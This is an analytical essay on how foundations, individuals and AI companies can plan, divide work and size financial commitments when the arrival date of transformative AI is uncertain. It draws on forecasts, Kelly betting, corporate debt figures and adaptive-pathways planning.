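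Plans are hard to compare if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, because almost every plan has some tiny chance of preventing it and would therefore be worth any finite sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that infinite values also violate the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Some people still argue that the possible loss is so large that probabilities hardly matter. If they treat the loss as infinite, their argument has the same form as Pascal's argument for believing in God.

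High stakes don't automatically favour early preparation, even with finite values. If transformative AI without good preparation would be as catastrophic in 2040 as in 2029, the possible loss is equally large in both branches. The choice then depends on how much each plan reduces the chance of that loss. If AI comes late, Build might reduce it more than Sprint does, because new research and institutions would have time to take effect. Advocates of Sprint need to argue that the danger is greater, or money more effective, if AI comes early.

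The claim about unequal losses is much stronger for some preparations than for others. Suppose a team to test new AI systems would waste 2 points if AI came late and save 40 if it came early. The team would be worth funding if the chance of AI coming early was above about 5%. Strict emergency rules that would lose 40 points if AI came late and save 60 if it came early would be worth imposing only if that chance was above 40%. A government that put the chance at 10% should therefore fund the team but not impose the rules.

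Sarma and colleagues accept the argument for security and advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building the means to test for it earlier than necessary. For workers who lose their jobs to AI, they think governments can mostly wait for measurable effects before responding. But retraining programmes, portable benefits and money for better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that wants to respond in time has to begin that work before the job losses appear.

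## Dividing work between early and late arrival

The foundation's Staged plan relies on holding money back until there is better evidence, but working time can't be saved for later. A researcher who spends five years building an institute can't also spend them on emergency planning, and a ministry has few staff who understand AI. People, funders and governments who want the arrival of transformative AI to go well have to decide how much of today's work should prepare for early arrival and how much for late arrival.

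### Discounting a slow project

Suppose a project has its whole effect at date T and is worthless if transformative AI comes first. If the chance of arrival by T is F(T), this risk reduces the project's expected value to 1 − F(T) times what it would otherwise be. To match a project that takes effect immediately, it has to be 1 / (1 − F(T)) times as valuable without that risk.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Share of value the project keeps | How many times as good it must be |
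|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 35% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

Toby Ord estimates a one in five chance that AI arrives before a new book of his takes effect, so the book needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as his best quick project to be worth writing. He had previously thought there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so in the Forethought essay Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

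The discount is severe only for people confident of very early arrival. The LEAP experts give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so by their forecast even a thirteen-year project needs to be only 1.25 times as good as one that pays off today. Lifland and colleagues, who use a different threshold, give a 35–65% chance before 2028, so by their forecast a project that pays off at the start of 2028 has to be between 1.5 and 2.9 times as good.

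The formula undervalues some projects. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished research to AI systems, which would then have a human agenda to follow instead of relying entirely on their own judgement. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving first and the unfinished work would still be worth 40% of the finished project, the project keeps 70% of its value, not 50%. Handing over the work only helps if people can trust those AI systems and have time to use the results. It also works better for research than for an unfinished degree or political movement.

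### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

The discount covers the chance that a project finishes too late. It doesn't cover how much difference the work makes in each scenario, which may favour early arrival. When Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this argument, nearly everyone thought late arrival much more likely. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. It might take ten times as much work as people have done so far, or a thousand times.
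2. When the difficulty is that uncertain, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success.
3. An extra year of work is therefore worth less when the total is larger. Added to 100 researcher-years, it does ten times as much good as when added to 1,000.
4. If AI comes late, many more people will have had time to work on the problem. If it comes early, today's researchers will have done much of the work that anyone ever does.
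5. An extra year of work is therefore worth more in the early scenario, provided that scenario happens.

Researchers can also foresee more accurately what will be useful in the near future. Cotton-Barratt multiplies the three factors together:

value of early work / value of late work = (p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

Here 1 stands for early arrival and 2 for late, p is the probability of each scenario, n is the relevance of today's work to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, counting the next 20 years as early and the following 50 as late. Their median answers were 0.22 for p1/p2, 1.5 for n1/n2 and 10 for r2/r1, which makes work aimed at early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival. But the researchers disagreed widely, and combining their lowest answers gives 0.12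 while combining their highest gives 153.

The formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. Late work was then about one and a half times as valuable as early work. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth is between the two results, and concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude.

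The 2015 estimates are out of date, but planners can put their own numbers into the formula. With an illustrative 35% chance of the fast branch and equal foresight in both cases, work aimed at early arrival is more valuable if late arrival would attract more than about 1.9 times (65/35) as much total work as early arrival would.

The extra value of early work shrinks as more people do it, so not everyone should switch to it. Suppose a community has 100 units of work, each unit helps only in the scenario it is aimed at, and returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt describes. If nobody else will ever work on the problem, the community does best to match the probabilities and aim 35 units at early arrival. If other people will add 100 units before a late arrival, it should aim 70 units at early arrival and leave more of the late work to them.

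A career decision can depend on how much extra weight someone gives to early arrival. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers someone who could start a policy job in 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. The post asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will arrive. It uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

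Starting work at once covers the first three periods and scores 60. The degree gives up the first 15 points and adds 40% to the next 45, so it wins narrowly with 63. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, when few people are working on the problem and it is easier to see what to do. Starting at once now wins by 90 to 63. Any multiplier above 1.2 would have reversed the result. The author adapted the figure of three from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and concedes it may be quite wrong.

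How people divide their work should depend on how dangerous they think AI is, as well as when they expect it to arrive. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that if AI will probably turn out well, most of the remaining danger may come from unusually early arrival, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on that case. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely might do the opposite, because their work may only be able to succeed if AI arrives late. Delaney finds the reasons for early work a little stronger and suggests acting on the date by which a person thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. This is a convenient way to lean towards early arrival but, as Delaney acknowledges, it is simplistic. Planning around any single date leaves out the value of projects that produce results much later.

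### What late arrival makes possible

Some projects grow for many years. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, and many new organisations never grow. A planner should discount a slow project for the chance that it fails as well as the chance that it runs out of time.

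Growth can outweigh the discount. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. A 35% chance of transformative AI within five years equals a constant chance of about 8.3% a year. After accounting for that risk, the expected value of something that grows by 10% a year barely rises. At 25% growth, it rises by about 15% a year.

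In the example with 100 units of work, suppose each unit that people put into training and new institutions grows to four by the time of a late arrival. The community should then aim about 44 units at early arrival instead of 70. That share is still larger than the 35% probability of early arrival, but compounding removes most of the excess.

The world would also be different if transformative AI arrived late. If it arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections. American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have made voters demand strict regulation. Ord concludes that people should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs the government or the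 leading companies. They should also avoid statements that would discredit them if AI came late.

Some projects make sense only if there is time for the world to change. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away.

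MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might do all the research and development of new AI:

| Date | What the world might look like | Work that becomes more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies gets there first, with few government safeguards | Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques |
| 2035 | Other companies, a government project or China may lead, perhaps after a brief AI winter | Outreach to students; support for politicians in junior posts |
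| 2045 | China and the United States are about equally likely to lead | Building up AI safety research in China |

### Does the work carry over?

In a comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival. Besides the arguments from neglect and foresight, he considered early arrival riskier and gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to stay useful and do little harm if AI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival to be generally less useful if AI comes early.

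If he is right, guessing wrong in one direction does more harm than guessing wrong in the other. If each unit of early work in the example with compounding also counts as one unit when AI comes late, the best amount of early work rises from 44 units to 58.

Some of the work done for early arrival will probably also help if AI arrives late. A team that tests today's AI systems gains skills and staff that it can use on later ones. MacAskill and Taylor agree that early work builds a research community that could turn to other problems. Delaney adds that people who prepare for early arrival can switch if AI progress is slow, while those who prepare for late arrival may have no time to switch if it is fast.

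But a switch in 2032 can't recover the years in which a new field or movement would have been growing. Some early-arrival work is also less useful if AI arrives late, such as building a close relationship with a company that later loses its lead. Another commenter objected that early-arrival work can do harm, arguing that people at Anthropic and elsewhere use the prospect of imminent AI to justify building it themselves, which advances the technology. Greenblatt's claim is most convincing for skills and technical tools, and least convincing for political bargains and companies that build frontier AI.

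### One person's choice and a community's portfolio

A person who divides their time between early and late work may do neither well. Someone who completes half a medical degree can't practise as a doctor, and an official who leaves government every other year won't reach a senior post. People also differ in what they can do. Suppose an employee of an AI company could contribute 10 units of early work or 2 of late work, and a student could contribute 2 of early or 10 of late. Together they produce 6 units of each if both divide their time equally, and 10 of each if both specialise, even though neither specialist has hedged individually.

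People can prepare for different arrival dates even if they share the same forecast. Delaney would have people at AI developers and in key government posts focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates. Ord makes a similar argument in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He wants the community to make sure that somebody is working on every plausible period. He thinks people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it, and people who can achieve something now should carry on. He warns against treating one date as certain and letting everyone else make the same bet.

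MacAskill and Taylor also divide the work by what each person can contribute. Assuming humanity avoids a takeover by AI, they estimate that the future would be worth 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) if AI automates its own research in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because a slower transition would leave more time to prevent a small group from seizing power. Leaving aside how likely each date is, a person should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more in it than in the 2035 scenario.

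MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. They advise people who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, to think about 2045. The estimates behind this advice are fragile, and they admit that on another day they might have rated the future highest if AI came early. The argument that money takes longer to use than existing expertise doesn't depend on those estimates.

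An older model seems to support the opposite advice for funders. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast a single funder should spend if it controlled all the money for AI safety. With a median arrival date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the answer was about 30% of its capital a year for the rest of the decade. With a median of 2040 it was about 12%, and with 2050 about 10%. The AI safety community was then spending at most 3%. The results depend on guesses about factors such as diminishing returns, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the model handles other people's research poorly, which matters most if AI comes late.

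The two pieces of advice are compatible, because money spent soon can still prepare for late arrival. For example, a grant in 2027 can train someone whose most important work comes in 2035. A large funder is also better placed than most individuals to balance the whole portfolio, since it can see what many people are working on and pay for what they have neglected.

### Who hedges too little?

Ord thinks the world at large prepares too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for late arrival. He told Wiblin that governments make the bigger mistake. Wiblin added that even officials who expect early arrival seem to have almost no effect on what their governments do.

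Cotton-Barratt offers a reason to expect this neglect. People hate to look silly, and if AI doesn't come early, preparations for early arrival will probably look like a waste of time in hindsight. A government is large enough to prepare for several dates at once. For example, the town in Ord's volcano comparison needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will protect the town only if the eruption comes later.

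The evidence that specialists lean too far towards early arrival is weaker. Ord sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but accepts that nobody can easily see the whole portfolio. *Timelines to what?* weights decisions by importance and by how much people could influence them, which puts 44% of the total before 2029, and expresses uncertainty about whether the field's present efforts are far from that. One commenter on Ord's essay thinks the specialists hedge too little against early arrival, because much research on problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) never explains how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

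Even a reliable count of who works on what wouldn't show whether too much work goes to early arrival. In the example with 100 units of work, the right amount of early work ranged from 35 to 70 units, depending on how much others would do later, how fast projects compound and how well work carries over, so a community that aimed 60% of its work at early arrival could be making a mistake or have it about right. Ord also gave these opinions in March and July 2026, before Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier. For anyone who accepts the new dates, a heavy focus on early work looks less excessive.

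Ord's advice to governments is therefore easier to accept than his criticism of specialists. Funders could test the criticism by sorting their grants by when they expect each one to produce results. If they expected hardly any to do so after 2032, for example, their portfolio would be weighted towards early arrival, even if no one had intended that.

### When a forecast changes a little

Elmore and tlevin (2025) disagreed on a forum for effective altruists about how much timelines should affect plans. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argued that a good intervention shouldn't depend on every small change in the forecasts. Elmore had seen people give up promising projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. These people treated the median date as a deadline and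 ignored both the good a project does along the way and the chance that AI comes later.

The arithmetic supports Elmore on small changes. If the chance that transformative AI arrives before a project pays off rises from 20% to 25%, the project has to be 1.33 times as good as one that pays off immediately, instead of 1.25 times. Few people can compare projects that precisely. The risk that AI arrives first also shrinks as a project nears completion. If the chance of arrival is a constant 8.3% a year, a five-year project starts with a 35% risk. After three years without transformative AI, the risk for the remaining two is only 16%. Someone who abandons the project then gives up most of its value to avoid a fairly small risk.

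tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought that narrowing the range of dates would still be very useful. Forecasts had also persuaded people in government to take AGI seriously. Elmore replied that dates cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger.

Elmore's rule is too strict for large changes in the forecast. If the chance that AI arrives before a ten-year project pays off rises from 30% to 80%, the project has to be 5 times as good as an immediate one to be worth choosing, up from 1.4 times. A new research field might then no longer be worth founding. If everyone chose only projects that worked equally well at any date, nobody would found such fields or write emergency plans that might be out of date in three years. Even a campaign for a pause depends on timing, because it needs long enough to win public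 support before the AI it is meant to stop exists.

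## Sizing financial commitments when one outcome can bring insolvency

The foundation could compare its plans by expected value because none of them would have bankrupted it. Many companies and investors with money in AI are less safe. A commitment can be profitable on average and still too large, because someone who loses nearly everything has little left to invest in the next opportunity.

### Why a good bet can be too large

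Suppose a stake in AI has a 40% chance of tripling in value and otherwise falls to 30% of its value. AI companies can also do well if progress is slow, so the 40% is not the probability of fast transformation. The average result is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.38 times the stake, a return of 38%.

If an investor with 100 stakes everything on this bet ten times in a row, the average result is 100 × 1.38¹⁰, or about 2,500. A few very lucky runs account for this high average. The most likely outcome is four successes and six failures, which leaves 100 × 3⁴ × 0.3⁶, or about 6. The investor has an 83% chance of ending with less than 100.

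Because gains and losses compound, the average logarithm of wealth indicates the typical result better than average wealth does. Staking everything on a 40% chance of tripling wealth and a 60% chance of losing 70% of it gives an expected log growth of 0.4 ln 3 + 0.6 ln 0.3, or about −0.28 per round, so typical wealth shrinks by about a quarter each round.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how to choose the stake that makes expected log growth as high as possible. For this bet, the derivation runs as follows:

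1. If the investor stakes a share f of their wealth, each unit of wealth becomes 1 + 2f after a success and 1 − 0.7f after a failure.
2. With a probability p of success, expected log growth is p ln(1 + 2f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − 0.7f).
3. This is highest when a slightly larger stake would add as much through success as it would take away through failure, so 2p / (1 + 2f) = 0.7(1 − p) / (1 − 0.7f).
4. Solving for f gives f = p/0.7 − (1 − p)/2.

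With p at 40%, the Kelly share is about 27% of the investor's wealth. The table compares it with other stakes over ten rounds, starting with wealth of 100.

| Share staked each round | Average return per round | Expected log growth per round | Average final wealth | Final wealth after four successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5% | 0.036 | 165 | 144 |
| 27% | 10% | 0.047 | 267 | 160 |
| 50% | 19% | 0.019 | 569 | 121 |
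| 100% | 38% | −0.283 | 2,505 | 6 |

Average wealth keeps rising as the stake grows, but the typical result is best at a stake of 27%. Above about 57%, the investor's wealth will probably shrink over time, even though every round has a positive average return.

The Kelly share is very sensitive to the probability. If p is 30% instead of 40%, the share falls from 27% to about 8%. It reaches zero when p is about 26%, because the average return is then zero.

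### What Kelly's formula assumes

Kelly's result assumes that the investor can make many independent bets in succession, knows the odds, and can choose any stake and change it between rounds. AI commitments rarely meet these conditions. A company can't easily shrink a five-year data centre lease after a bad first year, and stakes in ten AI companies that depend on the same customers may amount to one large bet.

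Nobody knows the odds either, but that doesn't automatically lower the Kelly share. An investor who thinks p is equally likely to be 30% or 50% should stake 27%, the same as if p were certain to be 40%, because the formula depends only on the average probability. But this average is probably too high, which is a reason to stake less. People look for bets that seem good, so they tend to choose ones whose chances they have overestimated.

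Staking half the Kelly share gives some protection against this mistake. If p really is 40%, the smaller stake produces 77% of the maximum log growth. If p is only 30%, an investor who stakes the full 27% loses about 1.7% a round in the typical case, while one who stakes half of that gains slightly. A more cautious investor could use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and choose the stake that does best at the least favourable probability. If p could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, that stake is 8%.

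### When log growth is the wrong aim

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximising log growth is right only for people who value every doubling of their wealth equally. Someone with a different attitude to risk should choose a different stake, however many times they can bet.

Many altruists care about how much good a cause achieves rather than their own wealth. A donor who provides a thousandth of a cause's money barely changes the total by winning or losing. The donor's second million therefore does almost as much good as the first, so expected value is a better guide than the log of their own wealth. But the donor still has to consider what other donors own. If the good a cause achieves depends on the log of everyone's combined money, the Kelly share applies to the whole pool. A small donor then does the most good by staking everything if less than 27% of the pool is in the AI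 stake, and nothing if more than 27% is. Many AI safety funders already have much of their wealth in AI, which is a reason for other donors to invest less in AI.

Diversified shareholders may also want a company to take risks that its managers would avoid. If an owner had equal holdings in 100 companies and each staked everything on an independent bet like this one, the owner would gain 38% on average and have well under a 1% chance of losing money overall. Employees and lenders can't spread their risk so easily. If all 100 bets depended on demand for AI, diversification wouldn't protect the owner either, who would have a 60% chance of losing 70%.

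### Ordering computing capacity years ahead

AI companies face this problem when they order computing capacity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it on the Dwarkesh Podcast, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and began 2026 at an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, the annual rate would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company had to choose its 2027 capacity long before it knew whether the revenue would come.

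Suppose it had ordered $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could prevent bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

The 20% shortfall bankrupts the company in this example because the order leaves no margin for error. Amodei also described a more sustainable business, using made-up numbers. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models. Its profit is $50 billion, so revenue could fall by a third before it lost money. When demand is weak, the company can use the spare capacity for research, but the resulting models won't bring in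 revenue in time to cover that year's costs.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this caution fit Amodei's forecasts. He argued that someone who expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years should want far more computing, and that Anthropic's orders seemed to fit a belief that the great economic value was ten years away. Amodei replied that the industry would probably earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030, but that a company could destroy itself by misjudging the date by one year. Extra computing also brings diminishing returns in research.

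Kelly's formula supports part of Amodei's reply. Under the formula, someone who is 90% sure that a stake will triple, and would otherwise lose all of it, should still hold back 15% of their wealth. Modest orders are therefore weak evidence that a company's leaders expect AGI to arrive late.

Anthropic then grew faster than tenfold. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May 2026, compared with about $26 billion on the tenfold path. In those months the danger for Anthropic was having too little capacity. The earlier caution still wasn't a mistake, because ordering too much capacity can bankrupt a company, which is worse than losing sales by ordering too little.

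### Is underinvesting the greater risk?

Executives at the largest technology companies often argue the opposite. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Axios, *Tech's AI message to Wall Street*, 2024). Other executives added that they could find good uses for any surplus capacity. In October 2026 Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, still defended early investment, saying "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*, 2026).

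The argument can hold for a company with plenty of money but fail for one that has to borrow. Suppose two companies can each order capacity that costs 100 and will be worth either 300 or 30, with the same odds as the AI stake.

The first company has assets of 400 and no debt. If it orders and demand is weak, it loses 70 and still has 330. If it doesn't order and demand is strong, it misses a gain of 200. The probability-weighted cost is 42 for overinvesting and 80 for underinvesting. The order takes a quarter of the company's wealth, slightly less than the Kelly share.

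The second company has only 50 and borrows the rest. If demand is weak, its capacity is worth 30, which isn't enough to repay the loan, so the company has a 60% chance of becoming insolvent. Lenders who knew these odds would ask for a repayment of 80 on a loan of 50 to break even on average (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50). The shareholders would still end up with 88 on average, so a diversified owner might approve. But the company would probably not survive to benefit from later opportunities. If a correction came first and transformative AI followed, the company with cash could buy its rival's chips cheaply.

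The Kelly share depends heavily on whether companies can reuse surplus capacity. If the stake kept half its value after failure, instead of 30%, the share would rise from 27% to 50%. If it kept 70%, the share would be slightly more than the investor's entire wealth. One company with spare capacity might well recover that much by renting it out. This would be harder in a correction, when many companies have surplus capacity at once and rents are low.

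### What the companies owe

The largest technology companies now borrow heavily, although most can afford to. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, reports that every major hyperscaler except Microsoft issued debt in 2026:

| Company | Debt issued in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $99 billion |
| Alphabet | About $80 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion |

Hyperscalers' debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their yearly earnings by $323 billion, according to Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment company Invesco that may include these companies' debt. These figures leave out a significant amount that separate companies have borrowed to build data centres for the hyperscalers. The earnings figure also excludes interest, tax and the falling value of equipment, which is a large cost for anyone who owns AI chips, so the comparison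 is less reassuring than it looks. After capital spending, Brill expects hyperscalers to have a combined shortfall of about $200 billion in 2027 and to generate spare cash again by 2029.

Even at Meta, which is very profitable, spending is rising faster than income. Its quarterly revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, while its capital spending nearly doubled (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Lenders still seem relaxed about large companies as a group. Financially strong American companies pay less than 0.8 percentage points more in interest than the government does, according to Brill.

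Oracle is more like the second company in the example. It has $125.3 billion of debt and has promised to pay another $288 billion for data centre leases that have not begun, according to CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). Its managers don't expect it to generate spare cash until the second half of its 2028 financial year. In *AI Patient Zero*, Dubitsky (2026) estimates that OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the $664 billion that customers have committed to pay Oracle. Dubitsky is a harsh critic who thinks Oracle's credit rating should be six notches lower. Even if that is too severe, depending on one customer is a serious risk because Oracle has to pay for its leases whether or not OpenAI can pay Oracle.

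In early December 2026, reports said that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, about the shortfall in Amodei's example. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December. The annual cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record 3.85% of the insured amount, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. S&P Global rates Oracle's debt one notch above "junk", the grade for risky borrowers.

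Lenders buy this insurance through credit default swaps. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders conventionally assume that a default would wipe out 60% of the debt's value. On that assumption, a seller who charges 3.85% a year breaks even if the yearly chance of default is 3.85 / 60, or about 6.4%. Over five years, that comes to about 28%. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk.

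CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, is in a much weaker position. In October the price of its credit default swaps implied a more than 60% chance that it would default within five years (Econbrowser, 2026, *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al*). The company owed $35.6 billion at the end of June and had recently issued bonds yielding 9.675% (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*). By 6 November investors were demanding a yield of more than 16%, and insuring its debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*).

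A higher yield endangers CoreWeave when it has to replace old loans or borrow more, though it doesn't change what the company pays on bonds it has already sold. At 16% instead of 9.675%, each $10 billion of new debt would cost over $600 million more a year. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company. He may be right about the business, but a company that depends on new loans can fail before it has time to prove lenders wrong.

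### When money is worth more in one branch

Another reason a company like Google may want more AI capacity than the average return would justify is that the capacity is a hedge. If AI takes customers from Google's search engine, the search business will lose money just as AI capacity becomes more valuable.

A worker can be in the same position. Suppose their income will be 100 in the slow branch and 40 in the fast branch, where AI takes over much of their work. They can buy an asset for 10 that pays 25 in the fast branch and nothing in the slow one. With a 35% chance of the fast branch, the asset pays 8.75 on average, a loss of 12.5%. But buying it raises their income in the fast branch from 40 to 55 and lowers it in the slow branch from 100 to 90. If they value each doubling of income equally, their expected utility changes by 0.35 ln(55/40) + 0.65 ln(90/100), or about +0.04, so the asset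 is worth buying despite its average loss.

The same asset would be a bad purchase for an AI engineer whose income would rise to 200 in the fast branch, because it would pay out when they need the money least. Whether an asset is a hedge depends on the rest of its owner's finances, so the example can't show what any particular person should own.

Altruists can apply the same reasoning to the good that money does. Suppose the fast branch has a 35% chance, and an asset doubles in that branch but falls to 40% of its value in the slow one, for an average loss of 4%. If a dollar does twice as much good in the fast branch as in the slow one, the asset does 23% more good than cash on average. If a dollar does half as much good in the fast branch, perhaps because nobody has time to spend it well, the asset does 26% less good than cash on average.

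### Chen's model of AI shares as a hedge

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at America's Federal Reserve Board, examines how such hedging would affect share prices. In his model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI's productivity. A singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Given the model's assumed attitude to risk, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before.

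Shares in AI companies pay off at just that moment. Their part of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow 3.2-fold, while those of other companies grow only 1.2-fold. Households therefore pay more for AI shares in advance:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI share price, in years of dividends | Other share price, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
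| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The hedge is only partial, because most households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. If they could, most of the extra price would disappear.

The model doesn't show how much the fear of losing out to AI adds to today's share prices. Technology shares have outpaced the wider market since 2015, which is consistent with the model, but part of the difference reflects growing profits. The model also fails when the probability of a singularity is high. At about 8.3% a year, the probability of the fast branch in the earlier examples, its formula gives no finite price for either kind of share.

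AI agents wrote the main text from Chen's outline, and Chen warns that one result, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. It holds only if there is no risk of extinction. The figures for share prices don't depend on it.

Governments could provide a hedge that markets don't. In a more extreme version of the model, AI multiplies total consumption by ten but halves household consumption. A 30% tax on the AI owners, passed on to households, would raise household consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27% of the money were wasted. Chen suggests governments design such transfers in advance.

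### Will the hedge pay?

Like a bet on rising interest rates, such a hedge would be useless after a catastrophe and would hardly matter in a world of abundance. It also depends on institutions that a fast transformation might damage. A small group could seize power and ignore existing property rights, or a government might nationalise the leading companies. The hedge's seller might also be bankrupt.

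For the worker with an income of 40 in the fast branch, these doubts can reverse the decision. If the asset paid out only half the time when transformative AI arrived early, the worker would be better off without it. It is worth buying only if it pays out in at least 80% of those cases.

AI shares could fail this test even if property rights survived. Under the illustrative probabilities for the four branches, the fast branch has a 29% chance of including a market correction. If a correction made the worker's shares worthless, the shares would pay out in at most 71% of fast-branch cases. The worker could lose both their job and their savings in the same few years, even though AI had advanced as quickly as they feared.

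## Setting review points and updating the plan

The foundation's Staged plan works only if the board notices when the evidence has changed and can move its reserve in time. A board that only promises to monitor AI may do neither, because news keeps arriving and there may never be an obvious moment to act. It is safer to decide in advance which observations matter, who will check them and how the board will respond.

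### Plans with several routes

Water managers have long faced a similar problem. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method called adaptive pathways for planning flood protection and water supply in the Netherlands. Planners list the actions they could take and work out the conditions in which each would stop being good enough. They then map the possible sequences of actions, marking where they could switch from one sequence to another. The plan sets out the first actions, the steps needed to keep later options open, and the observations that will lead planners to switch.

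Suppose a town's dikes are high enough until the sea has risen by 50 cm, and a flood barrier takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the town has to start building once it has risen by 35 cm. If it rises by 2 cm a year, the town has to start at 20 cm. In the meantime the town should keep houses off the land where the barrier would stand, because doing so costs little now and any houses built there would be hard to remove later.

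People planning for AI need the same kind of margin. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. On its original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the foundation needs a year to hire staff and sign contracts, that length will double three times at that rate while it prepares. To be ready when AI can do projects that take a person a month (about 160 hours), the foundation has to start when AI can do 20-hour ones. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would have to start at two and a half hours. If the doubling time stayed at four months but the foundation cut its preparation to four months by agreeing terms with partner organisations now, it could wait until AI reached 80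 hours.

Staged gives the board more options later than the other plans do. The board can still change it into something close to Sprint or Build, while money committed to either of those is hard to get back.

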